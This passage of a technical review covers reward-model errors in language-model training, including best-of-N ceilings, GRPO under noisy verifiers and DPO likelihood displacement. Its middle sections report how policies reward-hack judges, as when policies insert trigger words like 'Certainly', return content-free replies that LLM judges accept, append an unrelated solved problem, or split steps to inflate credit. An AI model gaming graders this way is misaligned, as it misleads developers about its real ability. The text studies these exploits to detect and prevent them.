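PRISM's hard negatives depend on the claim that a later step is invalid if it comes too early. That is often true, for example when the step uses a quantity the solution hasn't yet defined, but some of these negatives are valid. Response B solves 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 + 17 × 4, then 340 + 68, then 408. After the first expression, PRISM's method would use "408" as the negative, even though it is correct and many people would skip straight to it. Some steps can also come in either order, such as working out 17 × 20 and 17 × 4.

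Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a later step may be mathematically valid, but they don't estimate how many of their negatives are acceptable continuations. The contrastive loss limits the harm from such negatives because it only requires the original next step to score higher than the jump ahead. A developer who wants short solutions might not want even this preference for the original step. Binary cross-entropy would do more harm because it would train the model to score the jump close to 0.

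After the later-step negatives were added to pairwise training with a curriculum, the reward model accepted 47.1% of incorrect steps, down from 60.6%, and rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 7.2%. Some of the newly rejected steps may be sound shortcuts, though a stricter threshold would also make the model reject more correct steps. One could check by having people label a few hundred of the later steps as acceptable or unacceptable where PRISM inserts them.

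The gain on PRMBench also came mostly from one kind of test. The score for simplicity, which covers redundant and circular steps, rose from 52.1 to 59.7 by the end of the curriculum, while the score for soundness stayed at 71.0. Most of the gain in simplicity had already appeared after training on the 12,000 pairs without later steps, so the hard negatives can't account for all of it. Because the soundness score didn't change, there is little evidence that PRISM has become much better at recognising false statements.

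### The ceiling on best-of-N

The case for reducing false positives at the expense of more false negatives rests on a result about best-of-N. Suppose a fraction p of the policy's responses to a prompt are correct. The reward model gives each response a yes or no, and best-of-N picks at random among those with a yes. Write FPR for the share of incorrect responses that the model accepts and FNR for the share of correct responses that it rejects. Out of all responses, the model accepts p(1 − FNR) that are correct and (1 − p)FPR that are incorrect. With enough samples, at least one response will almost certainly get a yes, so the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of accepted responses that are correct:

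$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}{p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

If 30% of responses are correct and the model accepts all of them along with 20% of the incorrect ones, the accuracy of the selected response can reach at most 0.30/(0.30 + 0.14), or 68%. Eight samples get within a point of that limit, and further samples hardly help.

Agrawal and colleagues say that false negatives only slow best-of-N down, but they prove this for a model with no false positives. Such a model has a ceiling of 100% however many correct responses it rejects. If it rejects half of them, best-of-10 is right 84% of the time instead of 97%, and best-of-32 is right more than 99% of the time. When there are false positives, false negatives lower the ceiling too. With 20% false positives, rejecting half of the correct responses lowers the ceiling from 68% to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.14), or 52%.

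The two error rates affect the ceiling only through the ratio FPR/(1 − FNR). At the step level, this ratio is 0.73 for Qwen-PRM-7B and 0.54 for PRISM. Suppose that 30% of solutions are correct, each incorrect solution has exactly one wrong step, the judge rejects a solution if it rejects any step, and its errors are independent. The ceiling is then 37% with Qwen-PRM-7B and 44% with PRISM. But PRISM accepts only 26% of correct ten-step solutions, compared with 62% for Qwen-PRM-7B, so it needs more samples to reach its ceiling.

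Most real reward models depart from these assumptions by giving graded scores. Best-of-N picks the response with the highest score, so its accuracy depends on how many of the very highest scores go to incorrect responses. Accuracy can therefore rise above the ceiling for a threshold of 0.5, or fall as N grows. The formula can't produce such a fall, but Cobbe and colleagues saw one beyond about 400 samples.

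Reward models with the same average error rate can also have different ceilings if their errors are distributed differently across prompts. Suppose 30% of responses to every prompt are correct, and the model accepts all incorrect responses to one prompt in five and none to the others. Its overall false-positive rate is 20%, as before, but the average ceiling is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 30% = 86%, compared with 68% when the false-positive rate is 20% on every prompt.

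Voting often removes the ceiling. In the example with a ceiling of 52%, the reward model accepts 15 correct responses for every 14 incorrect ones. If all the correct responses share one final answer, that answer wins a vote over many accepted responses, even if all the incorrect ones agree with each other. The vote can still fail if the reward model accepts a common wrong answer at a higher rate than wrong answers in general.

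### What PRISM changed in search and policy training

Agrawal and colleagues tested PRISM with best-of-N and with guided beam search, in which a policy extends several partial solutions and the judge decides which to keep. On samples of mathematics and programming problems, they report accuracy gains over the original Qwen-PRM-7B of up to 33% for best-of-N and 22% for guided search. In best-of-N on mathematics, the gains were larger when a Llama model wrote the solutions than when a Qwen model did, which suggests that PRISM helps most with unfamiliar responses. But the mathematics tests used only 100 problems from MATH and the AIME 2024 competition. Both methods chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the judge's scores, so these experiments didn't test the ceiling directly.

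They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO, using each judge's scores as the reward.

| Test set | Policy trained with Qwen-PRM-7B | Policy trained with PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 42.5% |
| MATH-500 | 14.2% | 15.8% |
| AMC | 3.6% | 9.6% |
| Minerva | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AIME | 0% | 0% |

The gain of 11.4 points on GSM8K is large. Accuracy on the harder sets is so low that the differences come from a few problems. The AMC figures correspond to three and eight correct answers out of 83. The results also don't include the policy's accuracy before training, so it isn't clear how much either reward model improved it. PRISM was the better reward in this experiment, but the two judges differ in both error rates, so the fall in false positives may or may not have caused the gain.

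### Whether false positives are worse in policy training

The ceiling applies to selection from a fixed policy and doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Suppose a reward model's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, and are otherwise random. A correct response then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate (FNR), and an incorrect one earns an average reward equal to the false-positive rate (FPR), so the average difference is 1 − FPR − FNR. A 20% FPR alone reduces this difference from 1 to 0.8, and so does a 20% FNR alone. But for best-of-N with 30% correct responses, the 20% FPR lowers the ceiling to 68%, while the 20% FNR leaves it at 100%.

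GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, so which kind of random error is worse depends on how often the policy is correct. When 30% of responses are correct, a 20% false-positive rate leaves a smaller normalised difference in reward between correct and incorrect responses (1.61) than a 20% false-negative rate does (1.87). When 70% are correct, the two figures swap.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random errors in the reward affect training. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. Each time a prompt came up, they decided at random, with a set probability, whether to reverse every test result for all 16 responses. Without errors, the policy's average score late in training was 0.890. Error rates up to 20% lowered it by less than one point, and 30%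 lowered it by about two. At 40%, the policy's best score fell by eight points. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at an error rate of 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

GRPO tolerates errors that reverse all the results in a group fairly easily. Such an error reverses every advantage in the group, so with error probability e the average advantage is (1 − 2e) times the correct one. At an error rate of 20%, it is still 60% of its correct value. Errors that affected individual responses did more harm. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.891 when errors reversed whole groups, 0.864 when they reversed all the results for single responses, and 0.854 when they reversed single test results, compared with 0.900 without errors. The last two figures come from only two runs each.

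Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in 25 combinations. The design can't show that false positives are worse than false negatives, because each error applies to a whole group of responses. Take a group with responses A and B correct and C and D incorrect, and rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. A false-positive error changes the rewards to 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a false-negative error changes them to 0, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO learns nothing from either group. If both errors occur, the rewards become 0, 0, 1 and 1. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from a small effect of a penalty for badly formatted answers. The measured scores differed, but not consistently in one direction, and each combination had essentially one run. With 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, the best score was 0.878, against 0.896 with the rates swapped.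 With rates of 50% and 15%, the policy did better when the higher rate was for false positives (0.886 against 0.860).

Two runs used language models as judges, which make more realistic errors. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, while one trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge peaked at 0.704 and then got worse. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but a smaller share of the results the smaller judge accepted were correct. This fits the view that false positives cause the harm. However, this share also falls when the policy gets worse, and the judges assessed different responses, so Plesner and colleagues draw no conclusion about which kind of error matters more.

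The better argument against false positives in policy training applies to a reward model's consistent errors rather than random ones. A policy can learn to produce a kind of wrong response that the reward model always accepts, and so earn full reward. If the model always rejects a certain kind of correct response, the policy can often earn the same reward with another kind of correct response. Testing this argument would require keeping the same errors throughout training and varying the false-positive and false-negative rates separately. Without such a test, the average false-positive rate is a poor guide to the risk, because one wrong response that the model always accepts may matter more than many that it accepts occasionally. For the same reason, some developers look for wrong responses that the model consistently accepts and add them to the training data as negatives.

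## Reward hacking and the use of discovered exploits as negative examples

A test set evaluates a reward model on responses collected before training, but training shifts the policy towards whichever responses score highest, including those that score higher than they should. A false positive that is rare in the test set can therefore become the policy's usual response.

Suppose half of a policy's responses are correct and earn an average reward of 0.9, because the reward model rejects a few of them. Nearly all the rest are ordinary mistakes, with an average reward of 0.1. One response in a thousand is an exploit, a wrong response that always earns 1. Each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of response by e raised to the power of its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After k rounds, the policy is optimal under the standard objective with a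 KL coefficient of 1/k.

| Rounds | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Exploit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 97.9% | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.89 |
| 30 | 96.1% | 0% | 3.9% | 0.90 |
| 62 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.95 |
| 90 | 5.8% | 0% | 94.2% | 0.99 |

Accuracy nearly doubles in the first five rounds and later collapses, while the average reward keeps rising. The reward model never changes. It accepts about 10% of the starting policy's incorrect responses, and the exploit adds only 0.2 percentage points to that figure. By round 90, it accepts almost every incorrect response the policy generates. The ceiling on best-of-N depended on a fixed share of incorrect responses, which policy training doesn't guarantee.

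Training can reinforce an exploit only after it appears, but training samples far more responses than most test sets contain. A run of 200 steps with 512 responses per step samples 102,400 responses, so an exploit that starts at a rate of one in 10,000 should appear about ten times, even if it never becomes more common.

### Which errors do the most damage

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors into a verifier and trained policies against it. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the team could measure true accuracy throughout. Most of the errors were systematic, meaning they depended on the content of the response, so the policy could learn to trigger or avoid them. The policies were a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model,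 trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO.

| Verifier | Qwen3 accuracy | OLMo 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
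| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the policies' scores by 3 and 6 points, while accepting any response with the word "Certainly" lowered them by 21 and 39. Even these lower scores overstate what the policies learned, because part of the improvement comes from less random sampling. Qwen3 solved 53.3% of the problems before any training when sampled at a lower temperature.

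The two words had different effects because they changed the rest of the response to different degrees. With "Certainly", the policies opened with the word and then solved the problem mostly as before. Once nearly every response earned full reward, the rewards no longer differed enough to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving. With "python", the policies wrote code and made up its output, so training reinforced a way of answering that usually fails.

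To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^{*}(y)$$

Here S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage each would get from an error-free verifier. Suppose two of four responses to a problem are correct, so that correct responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, C is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The team then trained OLMo 3 about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

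| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. Among phrases associated with wrong answers, the common ones caused a collapse and the rarer ones died out. The rarer ones likely died out because correct responses also earn full reward, so an exploit loses its advantage if the policy learns to solve the problems before the exploit spreads. All the phrases appeared in at least 5% of responses at the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about exploits that begin in one in a thousand responses.

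Policies also learn an exploit only if the verifier rewards it reliably enough. When the verifier accepted responses containing "python" 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the word at all. A verifier that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, produced worse policies than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it had fewer false positives at the start. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided error pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

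False negatives did much less harm when the policy could avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo 3 learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words, and both then improved at arithmetic. This supports the argument that consistent false positives are more dangerous than consistent false negatives. But if a verifier rejected every correct answer to one type of question, the policy would have no way to earn reward on those questions.

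The same error can affect policies differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word did not harm it. But accepting near misses lowered its accuracy, while the same error only stalled the other two policies.

Using the error-free verifier on one training step in ten was enough to prevent most of the damage from errors that caused a plateau, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. In most cases, the policies kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then gave every response the same reward, and the policies learned only from the steps that used the error-free verifier.

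### Adding empty replies as negatives

One remedy is to add known exploits to the reward model's training data, labelled as incorrect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many language-model judges accept replies with no content, even when given the correct answer for comparison. To make negative examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judging examples. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task, and labelled it "no". They excluded from the training data the empty replies that they later used for testing.

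Negatives that only announce a solution are easy to produce, and their labels are almost always right because such sentences rarely contain the answer. PRISM's later-step negatives can be mislabeled, since a later step may be valid.

The fairest comparison is with an earlier judge trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the original 160,000 examples. On questions like those in its training data, that judge accepted only 0.1% of empty replies, and the new negatives reduced this to zero. On general reasoning questions, the new negatives cut the acceptance rate from 11.5% to 0.1% for one type of empty reply and from 11.0% to 2.9% for another. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on the same data still accepted one type 5.1% of the time, so the larger model wasn't more robust.

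Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the added examples made the judge too strict, although all of them are labelled "no" and they make up 11% of the new dataset. On 2,500 ordinary responses, the new judge's agreement with GPT-4o was 0.91, the same as the earlier judge's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On 500 responses judged by people, agreement was 0.90.

These tests used fixed replies, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones. Later work, including *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), shows that training a reward model on known exploits can leave it open to others.

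### Generating negatives from the reward model's own failures

Instead of waiting for exploits to appear, a developer can search for them. REFORM, a method that Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) describe in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, uses a scalar reward model to find its own errors. To find bad responses that score well, it starts from a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad responses. At each position i, this policy π⁻ proposes its k most likely tokens, and REFORM picks the one that maximises

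$$r(x, y_{\le i}) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The first term favours tokens that raise the reward model's score, and the second keeps the text fluent. To find good responses that score badly, REFORM starts from a policy trained on the original preferences and looks for low scores instead.

Pathmanathan and Huang ran this search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fitted best, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence it most. They kept a new bad response only if it outscored the original preferred response, and a new good response only if it scored below the original rejected one. They then paired each new response with the original it had been misranked against and retrained the reward model from scratch.

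The new pairs increased the training data by 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, and from 73,907 to 81,297 in the BeaverTails safety dataset. These increases equal exactly two new pairs for every pair searched, the number expected if every search succeeded, so the totals may be upper limits.

The retrained models lost less accuracy than the originals, on average, when test responses contained padding, repetition or misspelled harmful words, but did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails, a loss of about three and nine pairs respectively out of 512 in each set. Policies trained with the new reward model were slightly less harmful, according to a Gemini model. Changes in the diversity of their responses were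 small and mixed.

One weakness of REFORM as a defence against reward hacking is that it was only about as good as simpler searches at finding bad responses that score too high, which are the ones a policy can exploit. It was clearly better than those searches at finding good responses that score too low. The labels also depend on the two policies writing the intended kind of response. A separate evaluation used Gemini and GPT-4 to check this, but no person reviewed the pairs before training.

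### Penalties added during training

Baldo and colleagues look for exploits while the policy trains and leave the reward model unchanged. In their method, Dynalize, a language model writes penalties for patterns that the reward model seems to favour. A response's reward is its score from the reward model, minus 0.5 for each active penalty it triggers.

Every five training steps, the large model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses, along with each one's score and whether training is reinforcing it. It can add one penalty at a time, and only for a pattern it finds in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller judge checks every response against the list of penalties. A penalty lapses when no sampled response triggers it.

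They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing. Both reward models were Bradley–Terry models, and the team measured quality with a separate benchmark for each task. The reward-model scores below are averages over late checkpoints.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
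| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model doesn't score. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum behind the writing prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

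Penalties greatly reduced the decline in quality, but both policies still finished below their best scores. In counselling, about half of the advantage that penalties gave late in training came from one of the benchmark's five scales, which rates whether replies are natural and free of stock phrases. Scores on the other four scales improved by 0.19 to 0.35 points, so the benefit wasn't limited to style.

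The method has drawbacks. A judge has to read every response, and the list of patterns tends to grow because common ones never quite disappear. A penalty can discourage something harmless in moderation, such as an occasional "Okay". The method also can't penalize a pattern until it has appeared in several responses.

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether training on the discovered exploits could repair the reward model. They made about 15,000 new counselling pairs, in which the preferred response triggered no penalty and the rejected response triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. A new policy trained on the retrained model's scores still got worse on the benchmark while its reward rose, mostly through new patterns.

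The result is strong evidence against relying on a single round of repairs, but it doesn't rule out using exploits as negatives. The preferred responses also had to score in the top quarter under the original reward model, so the new pairs may have passed on its other biases. Repeated rounds might do better, although each would require retraining the reward model and restarting the policy. Zhao and colleagues had an easier problem, because an empty reply is wrong for any question, whereas a counselling reply that opens with "Okay" may be good.

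### Hacking under different kinds of reward model

Generative judges are open to exploitation too. Rahman and colleagues, whose critique-writing judge trained a better mathematics policy than an answer key did, saw three kinds of hacking along the way:

- Policies attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem that they could solve. The judge assessed the added problem and gave full reward, while accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero.
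- When part of the reward depended on the share of steps marked correct, policies split simple operations into many steps. One problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 later.
- When the reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps, policies put the whole solution into a single step.

The team stopped the first exploit by accepting only responses with one answer and nothing after it. Rahman and colleagues describe all three exploits as specific to generative rewards, but the last two come from the reward formula. Suppose the share of correct steps makes up 40% of the reward, and a solution has eight correct steps and two wrong ones. Splitting the eight correct steps into 18 raises the share from 0.8 to 0.9 and the reward by 0.04. A scalar process reward model used with the same formula would create the same incentive.

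Judges that score responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria, have similar problems. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to such a judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, by giving a bonus of 0.5 to any response with a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on instruction following and on health questions. Hacking appeared in six of eight runs. They dated its start to the point where the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

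| Training task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start of hacking | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
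| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful responses in the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common among unsuccessful responses. Within each task, policies found a feature sooner when its ratio was higher, probably because training reinforced the feature along with good responses. Self-praise had the lowest ratio, took longest to emerge and did the most damage. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that exploits associated with wrong answers are worse if they spread, although there were only six runs. The policy's ability to produce a feature also mattered. The fixed format spread slowly, and the starting model produced it only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

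Scalar models have often rewarded surface features, such as the farewells that Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions and the stock openings in the counselling experiment. These studies differ in their tasks, policies and labels, so we can't tell from them whether scalar or generative models are easier to exploit. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one policy with both kinds of model, but the judges differed in size and training data.

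Rahman and colleagues' experiment is closer to a controlled comparison. Their verdict-only, step-marking and critique-writing judges shared a base model and training problems, and each was used to train the same policy. Without the format rule, policies exploited all three judges by adding a solved problem. They reached full reward within 50 to 100 training steps against the two judges that assessed solution steps, while training against the verdict-only judge looked normal until about training step 400. Written critiques therefore didn't prevent this exploit. However, all three judges are generative, so the comparison doesn't show how a scalar model with the same base and labels would perform.

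### Signs to monitor during training

The clearest sign of reward hacking is a training reward that keeps rising while a more trustworthy measure of the same responses stalls or falls. To get such a measure, a developer can have people or a stronger judge assess a small sample every few steps. The sample has to come from the current policy, because the reward model's false-positive rate on old responses can stay low while the policy is exploiting it. A general benchmark may also miss the problem. Some of Wang and colleagues' reward-hacking policies scored about as well as before on Arena Hard, where a language model picks the winners, even though they had become worse at the task they were trained for.

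It also helps to compare high-scoring responses from early and late in training. Reading a hundred responses makes it easier to spot repeated openings, themes or self-praise than reading one. Once a developer suspects a pattern, labelling a sample of responses with and without it shows whether it goes with success or failure. Another warning sign is that rewards become nearly identical within each group. The prompts may have become too easy, or an exploit may have spread to most responses. The latter happened when the arithmetic verifier accepted near misses and its false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50.

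Sudden increases or decreases in length are worth checking. In the failed run that led Zhao and colleagues to study empty replies, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, the number of steps increased.

Language models can do some of this monitoring. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads prompts, responses and scores from a training log, compares early and late checkpoints, and estimates when hacking began. Its best version detected hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

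When these signs appear, the developer can stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint. In the counselling experiment without penalties, doing so would have raised the benchmark score from 3.37 to 3.69. Improving on that requires a better reward, and the best checkpoint trained with penalties scored 3.92.

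## How policy training can give too much weight to incorrect responses

Unlike over-crediting by a reward model, giving incorrect responses too much weight in the loss can harm a policy even when every label is correct. Their weight depends on the training objective. Three common objectives are DPO, which trains on pairs of responses; KTO, which trains on single responses labelled good or bad; and GRPO, which trains on groups of responses the policy has just sampled.

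### DPO and its gradient

DPO (direct preference optimization), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under the standard objective with a KL penalty, π* ∝ π_ref exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

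where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's:

$$L = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad d = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right]$$

The policy acts as its own reward model, and a response's reward depends on how much more likely it has become since training began. The gradients on the two log-probabilities are

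$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \log \pi(y_w \mid x)} = -\beta\,(1 - \sigma(d)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \log \pi(y_l \mid x)} = \beta\,(1 - \sigma(d))$$

Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response's probability is 1.2 times its starting value, and the rejected response's probability is 0.3 times its starting value. Then d is 0.14 and both weights have a size of 0.047, slightly below the initial 0.05. They fall to a tenth of their initial size only when the gap between the two log-ratios reaches about 29, so DPO keeps widening this gap long after the policy has learned which response to prefer.

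Several papers argue that the rejected response dominates this loss. *SGDPO* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2025) differentiates the loss with respect to the two probability ratios instead of their logarithms. The loss is then 1.2/0.3, or four, times as sensitive to the rejected ratio as to the chosen one. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) notes that the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability contains a factor of one over that probability. This factor grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, and the paper concludes that the updates do too.

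The arithmetic is right, but it compares changes of unequal relative size. A change of 0.03 is 10% of the rejected ratio but only 2.5% of the chosen one, and equal percentage changes affect the loss equally. Training also changes probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting the network's parameters. A small adjustment changes a probability in proportion to its current size, which cancels the factor of one over the probability. In log-probabilities, DPO gives the two responses equal and opposite weights that never exceed β, so any imbalance must come from how the probabilities respond to the updates.

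### How the chosen response can become less likely

DPO's loss falls whenever the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, even if both become less likely. Cho and colleagues point out that driving the rejected response's probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the chosen one. Researchers call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement".

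One cause is the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Lowering the log-probability of one output raises the score of every other output in proportion to that output's current probability, so the score of the most likely one rises most. The table shows an invented example of one update, with a step size of 1, that pushes down only the rejected output.

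| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's favourite | 70% | 80.3% |
| Chosen | 20% | 13.9% |
| Another alternative | 9% | 5.6% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected output could lose only one percentage point of probability, but the most likely output gains ten, mostly from the chosen output. Ren and Sutherland described this squeezing effect in earlier work.

DPO's upward push on the chosen output would cancel the side effect if the policy were picking between the chosen and rejected outputs at the same point in a text, but two responses share their context only until they first differ. Response B from the earlier example correctly adds 340 + 68 to get 408, while response C adds 340 + 58 to get 398. DPO's pushes on their shared opening cancel exactly. After that, DPO raises the probability of "408" after "340 + 68 =" and lowers the probability of "398" after "340 + 58 =", even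 though 340 + 58 is 398. The network processes the two contexts in nearly the same way, so lowering the probability of one continuation can also affect the other.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports a severe case in Pythia-410M, a small language model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The average log-probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35, and that of chosen responses fell by 11.90. In a response of 100 tokens, a fall of 11.90 means each token becomes about 11% less likely on average. The gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by 14.45, so someone who monitored only the gap would have thought training was going well. Displacement varied widely between models. On the same data, the chosen responses' log-probability fell by 6.24 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 0.06 with a LLaMA model of the same size.

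### Remedies for displacement

Mouiche and Bahi's remedy, Gate-DPO, weakens the push on rejected responses that are already unlikely. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the response's tokens. The gate is 0.99 when s is 0.2, 0.5 when s is 0.1, and 0.08 when s is 0.05. Shrinking the rejected term also narrows the gap that the loss sees, so the upward push on the chosen response lasts longer. A second version sets the gate from the response's least likely tokens. The table compares both with DPO and two older alternatives, IPO, which aims for a fixed gap, and Cal-DPO, which also aims for fixed reward values. The figures are changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M.

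| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, average probability | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Gate-DPO prevents displacement, but so does Cal-DPO, which has no gate. Gating made chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The evidence that it also improves responses is weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated policies' responses in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but these used only 30 prompts, and a 60% win rate over 30 independent judgments has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

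*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the KL penalty. The paper proves that DPO's loss is the same whether the penalty covers every possible response or only those in the dataset. In the second case, if some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high, the best policy gives each response in the dataset at most 1/e (about 37%) of its starting probability. This is because the function behind the KL penalty, t log t, is lowest at t = 1/e, where t is a response's probability divided by its starting probability. The paper's method, SquaredPO, instead uses (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. In the loss, this replaces β log t with β (log t)/t for both the preferred and the rejected response.

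Pipano and colleagues explain that the change strengthens the penalty on a chosen response as its probability falls. The formula also changes how long training pushes down the rejected response. When β is 0.01, the value they used for DPO, and the chosen response is at its starting probability, SquaredPO at first pushes the rejected response down harder than DPO does. Once the rejected response has fallen to 0.5% of its starting probability, SquaredPO's push is only about 6% as strong as DPO's initial push, while DPO's own push has weakened by only about 3%. SquaredPO may therefore limit displacement partly because it stops pushing down the rejected response earlier, even though it gives rejected responses more weight at first.

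They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to summarise Reddit posts. With DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data kept falling in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, only 4.21% did. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with the starting model's:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
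| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

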